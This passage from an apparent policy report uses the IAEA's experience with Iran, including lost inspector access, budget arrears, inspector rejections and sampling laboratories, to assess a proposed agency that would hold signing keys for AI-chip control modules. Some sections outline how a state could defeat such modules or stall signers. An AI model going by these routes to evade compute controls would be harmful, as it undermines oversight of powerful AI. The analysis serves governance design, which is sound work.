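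On June 8, 2026, Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites, including "440 kg of highly enriched uranium" that it had not verified since June 2025 (IAEA (2026)). Inspectors should normally check such material every month, and by mid-November 2026 they had missed 17 checks.

The uranium probably survived the June 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. It may still be in the tunnels, but the agency cannot confirm this. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has or where the fourth enrichment plant is, though diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Together, these gaps mean that the agency cannot rule out a small hidden plant with centrifuges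 and nearly weapons-grade uranium, though they are not evidence that one exists.

Neither side had changed its position by the November 2026 Board meeting. In his November 13 report, Grossi suggested "technical and gradual measures" that might let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency also said it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Iran had written that it could not discuss inspections under American threats, but promised to resume them fully once conditions allowed. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on November 19.

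### Iran's accusations and the replies

Iran accuses the agency of giving its enemies a pretext for war. In October 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Grossi's remarks had paved the way for the June attacks, according to *Iran says IAEA chief must avoid 'unfounded remarks' on peaceful nuclear program* (2025), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. The accusation is easy to understand because the assessment came 13 days before the attack and the Board's finding came one day before. Israel did use the assessment to call for action. Benjamin Netanyahu's office responded to it by declaring that the world "must act now to stop Iran", according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog*.

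That the assessment was useful to Israel does not mean it caused the attack. Netanyahu later said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, long before the assessment. Its findings also gave little support to the claim that Iran was about to build a bomb, because the violations were old and the agency saw no credible sign of a current program. During the June war, Grossi said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Baghaei replied that this came too late. The assessment had already included the main conclusion, though the agency could have emphasized it more. The agency could hardly have withheld its findings for fear of misuse, since the Board had asked for them and Iran's violations were real.

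Iran's accusation about confidential data is harder to assess. Iranian officials and state media have alleged that the agency passed on secrets, including the names of scientists whom Israel later killed. Nobody outside Iran has confirmed this, Grossi rejects the charge of partiality, and Israel has extensive intelligence sources of its own. In the autumn of 2026 Iran raised a more limited worry, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). After the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, Iran reminded the agency to keep its information from being "disclosed, misused or exploited".

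That fear is reasonable even if the agency has never leaked anything. A reward of that size could tempt a badly paid employee or contractor, and American intelligence exploited UNSCOM's work in Iraq. The agency's official reports can also help an attacker, because they describe what each plant contains and how much uranium a state has.

Iran's most persuasive argument is that nobody can expect normal inspections under threat of attack. Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), a paper for Board members, counts at least 17 waves of attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities between June 2025 and April 2026. Iran notes that Western governments dismissed its warnings of a new attack as a pretext, nine months before the attack came. On June 7, 2026, President Trump publicly threatened Iran's nuclear material again. Iran also points out that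 the IAEA itself stopped the inspections in June 2025 and decided to withdraw its staff.

Inspections also face practical difficulties. Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board in November 2025 that the damaged buildings were probably contaminated inside and unsafe even for Iranian technicians. Iran's atomic energy chief said in August 2026 that Iran wanted an agreed procedure for inspecting bombed sites before it admitted anyone, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). No such procedure existed, because nobody had previously bombed safeguarded facilities on this scale while they held nuclear material. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, argued that a state cannot bomb the sites and then treat the consequences "as a grievance against Iran", according to Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political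 pressure’ from nuclear watchdog*.

The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran's obligations continue. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). The four Western powers argue that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out and that safeguards duties are "not negotiable" (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). One of the four had bombed the sites, and the other three say they took no part in the strikes (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026)).

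Grossi has also faced the complaint that he never condemned the attackers. He told the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", and he has repeatedly cited General Conference resolutions that call such attacks violations of international law. But he has not said that the United States or Israel broke this rule. He has good reason to be careful because he hopes to verify a future agreement between Iran and the United States, though Iran can fairly say that he names its violations more readily than those of its attackers.

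The danger Iran cited justified keeping inspectors out of the bombed buildings for some months, but it does not explain why Iran has closed undamaged laboratories that it had opened in late 2025, or why it would not discuss a plant's design in a Tehran office. Iran could account for its uranium in writing without admitting inspectors, but that would tell the agency, and perhaps Israel, where to find it. Iran may be hiding the stockpile from bombers, from inspectors or from both. The agency cannot tell which from Iran's silence, and the threats against it make it more believable that Iran is hiding the stockpile only from bombers.

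### Did a credible verifier fail?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while Iran was being bombed. He argues that a verifier may be necessary but cannot be sufficient. He says an IAEA for AI would need enough access to find the largest data centers, check that chips were not disappearing and audit the most powerful AI systems, and enough credibility to persuade almost everyone that it was competent and neutral. The IAEA largely had both, he argues, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but the bombing happened anyway. Brundage still supports an IAEA for AI, and he expects computing to be easier to monitor than nuclear material because so few companies make advanced chips.

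Brundage argues that governments can agree on minimum standards where their interests coincide, for instance in keeping AI from going rogue, but that a verifier cannot tell them what to do about a state that rejects the rules. He also describes a "last-mile problem". Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment but could not see whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. With AI, an agency might track the ten largest data centers and still miss the thousandth, or fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature. There might also be less time to respond. The JCPOA aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, whereas Brundage thinks a dangerous change in an AI system might conceivably take hours or even seconds.

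Iran is an imperfect test of this argument, because the IAEA's access had been shrinking for four years before the first attack. By then the agency was working without the Additional Protocol and could not monitor the centrifuge workshops. Nobody bombed Iran's nuclear sites while the JCPOA's monitoring was in full operation, and Brundage himself thinks it plausible that the deal could have prevented the crisis. But saboteurs badly damaged a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, when most of the monitoring was still running. Iran's allies and air defenses were also much stronger then than in 2025, which may have done more than the monitoring to deter an attack.

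His premise about credibility is only partly right. Iran accepted the agency's figures for its declared uranium but disputed almost everything about the four suspect sites. Israel and the United States did not need to think the inspectors were wrong to attack. Even an accurate report of 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent is alarming, and better measurement would not have changed that.

The Iranian case supports Brundage's conclusion more strongly than his own example does. The United States invaded Iraq even though the inspectors' findings were reassuring, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran when the findings about its stockpile were alarming. The facts did not settle what powerful governments would do in either country. A verifier can still help when those governments want reassurance and are willing to believe it, as they were for several years under the JCPOA.

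The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, setting Iran back, but they were no substitute for verification. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's most highly enriched uranium before the strikes and has verified none of it since. Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after three months of the second war, the agency's assessment of the program had barely changed. The attackers may know more from their own intelligence, but other governments have no way to check it.

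A key would address one of Brundage's gaps, because signers could act on their findings without waiting for a great power to enforce them. It would help less with speed, because even if the signers recognized a danger as soon as it appeared, and it appeared at a random moment, the current signature would stay valid for another three and a half days on average. The key could only limit what happened after a change that takes hours.

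### Closing the door on a key holder

Iran took only a week to turn a parliamentary vote into a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and keeping inspectors out has taken no technical effort. A state defying a key-holding agency would have to do more, because its chips would still need the agency's signatures even with no inspectors in the country. To escape a pause, it would have to disable the check in each module, make the modules accept its own signatures, or replace the chips with ones without modules. Ansari estimates that altering chips one by one would be implausibly expensive, which suggests that freeing a large data center from the agency's control could take a long time.

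Expelling the inspectors would make tampering with the modules much easier, though, because nobody would come to look for traces of it. The state would also have plenty of time, because in ordinary weeks it would still receive the signature that works for everyone's chips. In the 74 weeks from June 13, 2025, to November 13, 2026, the IAEA could not check Iran's highly enriched uranium. A key-holding agency in the same position would have had to either sign 74 times without knowing what was happening to the modules or stop the whole world's AI chips because of one country.

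The agency would then have to assume the worst about that country. Suppose that 6 percent of the world's computing power is in older chips without modules, as in the earlier example, and another 12 percent is in modules behind closed doors. The largest cut that a pause could guarantee would be

100 − 6 − 12 = 82 percent

even if every other module worked perfectly. The actual cut might be 94 percent, if the closed country had not touched its modules. The signers could not find out until the pause began, and even then only if satellites or intelligence services could see which data centers kept running.

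An agreement could punish a country that refuses inspections with export restrictions like those Belfield proposes. These could take effect automatically, without a board vote, perhaps after one missed inspection and a month's warning, and they would hurt a country that depends on new chips. Iran's experience suggests including a wartime exception, since inspectors cannot work under bombardment. The exception should expire unless the agency renews it, and it should not cover undamaged sites. Otherwise any state with a hostile neighbor could suspend inspections indefinitely.

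War would also complicate the weekly signature. The IAEA could not reach Iran's regulator when the fighting started in 2026, and a country under attack might lose its internet connection for weeks. Its chips should keep working, since a common type of digital signature is only 64 bytes long and an operator could copy it down from a radio broadcast. But the state would have a strong military reason to remove the modules, because foreign officials might switch off its computers during the war, especially if its attacker had influence over one of the signers.

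### Threats against signers and the use of their findings

After the June 2025 war, the Iranian newspaper Kayhan accused Grossi of spying for Israel and called for his execution. Britain, France and Germany publicly condemned the threats against him. Grossi had no power to stop Iran's centrifuges. Someone whose signature kept the world's AI running would be in greater danger, and the people making the threats might want to control whether that person signed, rather than just take revenge.

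Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, a government could stop the chips by intimidating just one signer or destroying the building where that signer kept its key. A country losing a war to an enemy with better AI might be tempted to do this. Dividing each signer's key among sites in several countries would make a physical attack harder, but it would not protect a director whose family was threatened.

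The agency's findings could also do harm even if its staff were honest and safe. By refusing to sign, the agency would announce that an AI danger was serious enough to stop most of the world's AI computing. If one country's data centers kept running, other governments might conclude that they had both the evidence and the right to bomb those data centers. Inspectors would have supplied much of the evidence, including the locations, and satellite images of buildings still drawing full power would supply the rest. The key was supposed to replace enforcement by governments, but governments would return to sanctions or force against a state that had defeated its modules.

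States would probably use force mainly against weaker ones. Israel and the United States were willing to accept the consequences of attacking Iran, but nobody could attack American or Chinese data centers without risking a nuclear war. A weaker state might see the agency as a way for stronger states to choose their targets, and could cite Iran's experience.

An agency could reduce this risk a little by stating what it had not found as prominently as what it had found. The sentence about "no credible indications" of a current Iranian program should have opened the May 2025 assessment and every public statement about it. Netanyahu's office would still have quoted the parts that suited it, but other governments would have found that sentence harder to overlook. A founding treaty could also state that a refusal to sign never authorizes the use of force, though the IAEA members' earlier declaration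 that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities are unlawful did not protect Iran's facilities.

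## Who pays, and what happens when they do not

In June 2026, while IAEA inspectors were waiting to return to Iran's bombed sites, Rafael Grossi told the Board that the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August. The European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), a statement to the Board meeting of June 8–12, adds that more than half of the member states had not paid their contributions, including some of those that owe the most. The agency has run short of cash in three of the last four years. If a key-holding agency ran out of money, it might be unable to issue the signature that keeps the world's AI chips running.

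### How the agency divides the bill

Every member state must pay an assessed contribution to the regular budget. For 2026 these contributions add up to €439.0 million, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The agency collects part of this in dollars, with each dollar counted as one euro in the total. Of the total, €172.4 million, or 39 percent, goes to safeguards, and the rest goes to nuclear safety and security, nuclear science, help for developing countries and administration.

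The IAEA works out each state's share in three steps:

1. It starts from the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income and changes every three years. For 2025–27 the UN charges the United States 22 percent, its maximum. China's rate rose by 4.75 points to 20.004 percent, as The Japan Times (2024) reported.
2. It adapts the scale to its own membership. It charges the United States 25 percent, leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001 percent each, and multiplies every other state's UN rate by a coefficient that brings the total to 100.
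3. It adjusts the safeguards part. Poorer members used to get a large discount on safeguards, which the agency is phasing out. The last group with a discount now pays 88 percent of its normal rate, and 32 richer members make up the difference.

The coefficient for 2026 is

(100 − 25.021) / (99.965 − 22.021) = 74.979 / 77.944 ≈ 0.962

so China's rate is 20.004 × 0.962 ≈ 19.24 percent. Before the small safeguards adjustment, the United States owes about €110 million and China about €84 million, which together make 44 percent of the budget. Japan comes third with less than 7 percent. China's share has grown by nearly a third since 2024, so the agency depends more than before on two governments that are rivals in most things, including AI.

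Contributions are due on January 1, or 30 days after the agency requests them if that is later. While it waits for late payments, the agency can draw on its Working Capital Fund, which holds cash advanced by members. The IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) lists an advance of €152 for a new member at the 0.001 percent rate, which implies a total of about €15.2 million. The agency spends about €8.4 million a week from its regular budget, so the fund would cover less than two weeks. The Secretariat has proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million. EU members supported the idea in May 2026 but expected to discuss the details only in 2027, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026).

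### Why so much of the money is voluntary

In 2024 the agency's income was €724.1 million, including €423.3 million from assessed contributions and €258.6 million from voluntary contributions. Governments also lend experts and give equipment. Voluntary income is much less steady than assessed income. From 2023 to 2024, assessed income rose by 2 percent, while voluntary income fell by €34 million, mostly because governments gave €23 million less for assistance to Ukraine.

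Governments created this dependence. In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 9, 2026 column in The Korea Times, John Carlson and John Tilemann trace it to the Geneva Group, in which the major Western contributors have coordinated their views on UN budgets since the 1960s. In the 1980s the group began to insist that budgets rise no faster than inflation, and later that they not rise at all. At 2 percent inflation, a frozen budget loses 18 percent of its purchasing power in ten years. Governments paid separately for the programs they thought were vital. Tilemann saw this from inside the agency as chief of staff to both Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei.

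The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* again has no nominal growth, and it marks as "unfunded" the activities that can go ahead only with voluntary contributions. The European Union complains that nuclear security work relies too heavily on these contributions. Some safeguards work has relied on them too. Monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal in Iran cost about €10 million a year, and voluntary contributions covered much of that.

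The United States is a very large voluntary donor. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of American budget releases, lists $95 million for the IAEA, not far below the country's assessed contribution. The United States can stop this money without breaking any obligation. Donors can also attach conditions. At the end of 2024 the agency held €69.3 million that it could not count as income until it met the conditions in its donor agreements.

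### The rule on arrears

The IAEA has one penalty for members that do not pay. Under Article XIX of the Statute, reprinted in the IAEA's *Situation des contributions financières à l'AIEA* (2025), a member loses its vote once its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two years. The General Conference can make an exception if the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The rule kept one state from voting on Iran in June 2026.

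The two-year limit still lets the largest payers build up large debts. The United States could owe almost €220 million before it lost its vote. If it and China both stayed just under the limit, they would owe nearly €390 million, or 88 percent of a year's budget. States can easily stay under the limit because the agency publishes the minimum payment each affected state needs to make. Carlson and Tilemann think the rule has so far deterred long defaults.

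The rule works worst on states that are outside the system or nearly so. At the end of 2024, Venezuela owed €21.3 million, more than two-fifths of all unpaid regular contributions. It has blamed American sanctions for its debts to international bodies, which suggests that one member may be able to stop another from paying. North Korea, which left the agency in 1994 and has no vote to lose, still owed €195,000.

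A key-holding agency with the same two-year limit on arrears would have to issue about 104 weekly signatures before it could suspend a debtor's vote. A three-month limit would suspend the United States' vote in most years, because the country, whose budget year begins in October, has usually paid its UN dues late in the calendar year since the 1980s. A great power that kept losing its vote might well leave the agency and remove its chips from the agency's control.

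### The shortages of 2023, 2025 and 2026

In September 2023, Grossi told the Board that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries or the electricity bill. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that members owed more than €200 million and that 44 percent of them were in arrears. The Japan Times (2023) named the United States and China as the biggest debtors. Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through September. He knew of only one similar crisis, in 1995.

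Most of the money then arrived. By the end of 2023, unpaid contributions that the agency still expected to collect had fallen to about €45 million. In 2024 it collected 97 percent of that year's contributions, and the United States ended the year owing only €0.2 million to the regular budget. Late payment therefore caused the 2023 crisis, and a reserve covering a few months' spending would have prevented it.

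The next shortage was more serious. On November 21, 2025, the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) described a "serious liquidity situation" and noted that all EU members had paid in full. A long US government shutdown had ended nine days earlier and may have delayed some payments. But at the end of the year members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) calls the increase in the amount owed "unprecedented".

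The EU did not name the debtors, but one or both of the two largest payers, the United States and China, probably account for most of the €75 million by which unpaid contributions had grown in a year. Carlson and Tilemann blame both, and count Japan, South Korea and Australia among the reliable payers. The EU states had also paid. The remaining members together pay only about a quarter of the budget, so most of them would have had to default at once to produce such an increase.

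The agency kept operating past its mid-August 2026 deadline. In September its inspectors went to Bushehr and its Board referred Iran to the Security Council. Some money must have come in, or the agency must have stretched what it had. Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as ongoing that September.

### What Washington withheld in 2026

When a government has not paid by August, an agency cannot easily tell whether the government is paying late or refusing to pay. The agency can borrow from its reserve to cover a payment that will arrive in November, but it has to cut its work if the payment will never arrive.

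The United States now seems to be refusing some payments. The evidence is clearest for the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. By mid-October 2026 the United States had paid about 20 percent of its contribution for the year, according to a Washington Post report summarized in ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). Later that month, Koblentz (2026) wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Washington had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), the OPCW's new head told members on November 23 that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, and the agency may have to pause destroying munitions in Syria.

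It is less clear what Washington withheld from the IAEA. Stricker (2026) wrote on October 20, in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced US funding limits, although the State Department had said that both agencies advanced US security. The two are presumably the OPCW and the IAEA. No official figure for the IAEA seems to be public, and the limits could apply to the assessed US contribution, the voluntary one or both.

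Other agencies have had the same trouble, which suggests that Washington was not singling out inspectors. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that, as of August 31, 2026, the United States had paid nothing for that year and owed more than a full year's contribution from earlier years. Its October budget cycle cannot explain the older debt. China had paid most of its 2026 share and owed nothing from earlier years, so it was only late with the rest. The UN itself has had cash shortages since at least 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*, the Secretary-General has blamed them on late or missing payments, particularly by the United States. In June 2026 the General Assembly had to change its financial rules to ease the shortages.

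This pattern weakens a two-of-three rule, which depends on the signers failing independently. If all three were international bodies that charged members on the UN's scale, one budget decision in Washington could leave them all short of money in the same month.

### Has money ever changed a finding?

The United States used its money against the IAEA most openly in a dispute over Israel's membership rights. In September 1982, fifteen months after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, the General Conference narrowly rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and payments. Congress made further payments conditional on an assurance that Israel could participate fully. The agency gave the assurance, and the United States returned early in 1983. The pressure secured a political decision about a member's rights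 but did not alter any of the inspectors' conclusions about nuclear material.

No case has come to light in which money changed a safeguards finding. Several findings went against large contributors, including the United States over Iraq in 2003 and over the Iran nuclear deal after 2018. The agency also contradicted China when China was among its largest debtors. In August 2023 China banned Japanese seafood because Japan had begun releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant. At the September meeting where Grossi pleaded for money, he also reported that tritium levels in the water were below Japan's limit. That finding concerned safety, not safeguards, but the agency faced the same temptation to soften it.

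This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because an official who softened a report to please a donor would be unlikely to record doing so. Donors can also influence the agency more easily by controlling what it can afford to look for. Inspectors without money to travel produce no findings, and donors can earmark money for inspections in places that interest them. Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary funding can give donors disproportionate influence over priorities. They call the late payments by the United States and China "bullying behaviour".

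A more direct attempt is under way at the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. In February 2026 the United States threatened to leave unless the agency dropped its scenarios for reaching net-zero emissions. Mathiesen and Munster (2026) reported in *US two years behind on payments to energy club it threatened to leave* that the United States was already two years behind on its dues and that the agency had tried to accommodate its critics. The threat to leave probably mattered more than the unpaid dues, but the case still shows a large contributor demanding different analysis. Nobody has shown this happening at the IAEA's Safeguards Department.

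Donors could influence what an agency with compute keys finds by choosing which inspections to fund, even if its staff were completely honest. If the United States paid for extra inspections of Chinese data centers and no one paid for extra inspections of American ones, the inspectors would find more disabled modules in China, and every report would be accurate. The agency could avoid this by pooling all voluntary money for inspections, though some donors would then give less.

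### How long could the agency keep signing?

Suppose a key-holding agency had the IAEA's budget and scale, and its two largest payers stopped paying on January 1. Suppose also that every other member paid in full that day and that the agency spent the same amount each week. With a reserve of R million euros, the money would last for

52 × (1 − 0.4424) + R / 8.44 weeks

| Reserve | Weeks of signatures | Money runs out |
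|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | late July |
| €15 million, the IAEA's present fund | 31 | early August |
| €37 million, one-twelfth of the budget | 33 | late August |
| €194 million, the two missing shares | 52 | end of December |

The proposed increase in the Working Capital Fund would fund the agency for less than three more weeks. In a second year without payment, the reserve would be gone and the agency would again have enough money for 29 weeks. These results are close to Grossi's mid-August warning, but the match is partly luck because many smaller members had not paid either in June 2026.

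The agency could make the money last all year by cutting its spending by 44 percent in January, but only if it knew then that the payments were not coming. Without that cut, it would have spent half the year's budget by the end of June and would have less than €26 million left for the other six months, apart from any reserve.

The two states would have a strong reason to pay, though, because a missing signature would stop their own data centers first. The IAEA has never had such leverage over its contributors. But that leverage would fail against a government that wanted a pause, perhaps because its rivals had more chips, or one that had secretly disabled its modules. Either government could stop everyone else's chips by withholding payment and blame its legislature for the delay.

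An agency could keep signing through a budget shortfall at little cost, since signing costs far less than inspecting. If the staff and hardware for signing took 2 percent of the budget, or €8.8 million a year, a separate reserve of €15.2 million would pay for them for 90 weeks. This would prevent an accidental halt, but if inspections stopped, the agency would be relying on old information within months. A rule that stopped the signatures when inspections fell below some minimum would be worse, since it would again let a member stop the chips by not paying its dues.

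### Money that governments cannot stop

An endowment would free the agency from depending on annual payments. At a real return of 3 percent, producing €439 million a year would require €14.6 billion, and governments are unlikely to give that much at once. Endowing only the signing unit would take about €290 million, roughly twice what donors pledged for the IAEA's fuel bank. The fuel bank is a small precedent because it is funded by money donors have already given. In 2024 it cost €0.7 million to run and had an income of €0.6 million, none of it from assessed contributions.

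A government could freeze any endowment money held in its country. The investments could also create a conflict of interest, because a worldwide pause would probably crash share prices, and an agency that owned shares would lose money by refusing to sign. Safe government bonds would reduce this problem but earn less, so the fund would have to be larger. Members would also lose the ability to discipline an incompetent or abusive agency by cutting its budget, which is a serious loss when the agency can stop the world's AI chips.

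A levy on chips could raise the whole budget more easily. If manufacturers sold €300 billion of AI chips a year, a levy of 0.15 percent would bring in €450 million. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets more than nine-tenths of its income from fees, mostly for patent applications, so late payments by governments have little effect on its budget. A chip agency could require payment before activating each new control module, which would make the levy hard to evade.

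A levy on chip sales would make the agency's income depend on the growth of the industry it might have to stop. During a pause, sales would collapse just when the agency most needed inspectors to look for data centers that were still running. Collecting several years' inspection costs when a chip is sold would ease both problems. The levy would also come from a handful of companies, most of them American or Taiwanese, and the US government could order the American ones to stop paying. If it did, the agency could refuse to activate their new modules, but the companies might sell chips without them.

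Requiring members to pay a year in advance would be a more modest change. Some IAEA members already pay early, and by the end of 2024 the agency had received €87.5 million toward the following year. If every member had to pay for 2031 by January 2030, the agency would know about a default a year before it ran out of money. Governments would have to pay double in the first year, and legislatures that approve money annually might refuse. If a government was determined never to pay, the rule would only give the other members a year to decide whether to cover its share.

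## Staff, laboratories and the security of equipment

A key-holding agency would depend heavily on a small number of specialists, and on equipment that some governments would try to defeat. The IAEA has dealt with both problems for decades. On June 1, 2025, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. Budget constraints had delayed recruitment, according to the IAEA's *Personnel Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025).

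### Who does the work

The IAEA employs about 2,500 people (Di Sario, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, 2026). Around 870 of them work on safeguards, including about 275 inspectors who travel regularly (IAEA Bulletin, *Safeguards*). The IAEA reports that its staff carried out 3,136 field verifications in 2023, which took 14,302 days. If the 275 inspectors had done all of this work, they would have spent an average of about 52 days each in the field. Rafael Grossi's chief of cabinet complained to Di Sario that governments now expect inspectors to fly ten hours in economy class and then inspect a nuclear facility.

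Article VII of the Statute requires the agency above all to recruit people of the highest "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity", and only then to consider how much each member pays and how widely it recruits. Paying more evidently does not guarantee a government more posts. China pays almost a fifth of the budget but had only 39 of the 1,136 professional staff in June 2025, while France had 69. According to the IAEA, the Far East had 52 fewer staff than its contributions would warrant, and North America had 31 fewer. An AI agency would find it harder to recruit both on merit and from many countries, because a few countries have most of the people who design advanced chips and train the largest models.

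IAEA professional staff normally serve no more than seven years, though the agency makes exceptions. The limit brings in people with recent technical experience and opens posts to more nationalities, but it also removes people who know particular plants well. In mid-2025 the IAEA expected to lose almost a third of its regular professional staff within seven years, 277 through retirement and 83 because they were on their final contracts. It cannot replace inspectors quickly. New ones take a six-month introductory course, and the two most recent groups had 11 people each, according to the IAEA.

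Governments also lend the agency experts. Sixteen states funded 57 junior professional officers between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and others sent more senior specialists, known as cost-free experts because their governments pay them. The regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency depends heavily on such help to develop new methods and equipment, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). A lent expert follows the agency's rules while in Vienna but may hope for a promotion at home afterwards. Given the spying scandal over UN inspectors in Iraq, an agency with a compute key would be wise to use lent experts for research and training and keep them away from the key.

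### How Iran removed its most experienced inspectors

Under the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Director General proposes each inspector to a state by name. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The Additional Protocol makes refusal slightly harder, because a state that does not object within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector.

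Iran barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of a smaller group, reportedly eight people, all French or German. Grossi said they were about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran and knew enrichment technology unusually well. He called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran was responding to a critical statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany at that month's Board meeting. In November 2024 it agreed to consider accepting four experienced replacements.

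A state that can choose which inspectors to reject can remove much of the agency's expertise while hardly affecting the number of visits. Iran's defense, that it still accepted more than a hundred other inspectors, is true but doesn't address this loss of expertise. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to Fordow, an inspector noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. Someone who mainly inspected reactors might have missed the change.

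The danger would be greater for a chip agency, which might have only a dozen people able to recognize a well-made fake control module. If a state rejected a third of those remaining after each of three unwelcome reports, the agency would have about four left. The chemical weapons treaty partly addresses this problem by barring a state from removing anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection. A chip agency would also need to limit how many inspectors a state can reject each year, because Iran rejected inspectors between inspections. States would still need some way to object to a suspected spy, perhaps by presenting evidence to an independent panel.

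### From a cotton cloth to a finding

Environmental samples are the agency's best protection against a state that lies about its nuclear work, but the agency depends on laboratories that belong to states. Suppose two inspectors visit a warehouse where they suspect somebody once handled uranium. One puts on clean gloves and wipes a surface with a cotton cloth from a sealed kit. The other handles the bags and records the location, so that the first touches only the cloth. They wipe each spot with several cloths and bring back an unused one to show whether the kit was contaminated.

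The bags go to the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, about 35 kilometers from Vienna. Staff there give each sample a code that does not reveal the country or site. They screen the cloths for radioactivity and uranium, and keep some in reserve. They can analyze samples at Seibersdorf, but they also send many to a network of 26 qualified laboratories. According to the IAEA, these are in 13 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Brazil, and at the European Commission.

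Specialists then look for individual particles. In one method, they scan the dust with a beam of ions, which knocks atoms out of each particle so that an instrument can sort them by mass. A sphere of uranium dioxide one-thousandth of a millimeter across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. Roughly 90 million of these would be uranium-235 if the uranium were natural, compared with nearly 8 billion if it were enriched to 60 percent. A good laboratory is very unlikely to miss that difference.

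A laboratory could still make a mistake, or a government could order it to hide a result. The code makes a deliberate lie harder, because the staff do not know whether the dust came from their own country, an ally or an enemy. The agency can send cloths from the same spot to two laboratories and compare the results. It also sends the laboratories test samples of known composition and regularly organizes exercises in which they all measure comparable material. If a result is surprising, analysts can repeat the measurement on a reserve cloth or ask inspectors to go back.

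The benefit of using two laboratories can be estimated. If a government controlled two of the 26 and the agency chose a pair at random, the chance that it would choose both would be

(2/26) × (1/25) = 1/325

or 0.3 percent. Not every laboratory can analyze particles, though. If only eight could, the chance would rise to 1 in 28. The government would also have to guess which coded sample to falsify, although a very unusual mixture of isotopes might give that away.

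These precautions protect a sample after the inspectors have taken it. They cannot show who left the particles at a site, so Iran could accept that uranium was present at the suspect sites and still blame saboteurs. They also take time. On January 22, 2023, inspectors collected samples at Fordow that contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, and the result reached the press about four weeks later.

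A chip agency could use the same system to check control modules. It could buy or remove suspect chips, hide their owners' names, and send them to laboratories in several countries. The staff would recognize the manufacturer from the design, so the chips would be less anonymous than dust samples. Close examination would also destroy them. A sample of 300 chips would probably reveal tampering with 1 percent of the chips in a large data center, but at €30,000 per chip, it would cost €9 million. The agency would need a cheap, nondestructive test and could reserve destructive tests for the few chips that failed it. If the destructive tests took a month, as at Fordow, the agency would sign about four times before it had the results.

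### Seals and cameras that sign their data

In June 2026 Grossi said that the first goal of any visit to Iran would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Xinhua reported that the agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras.

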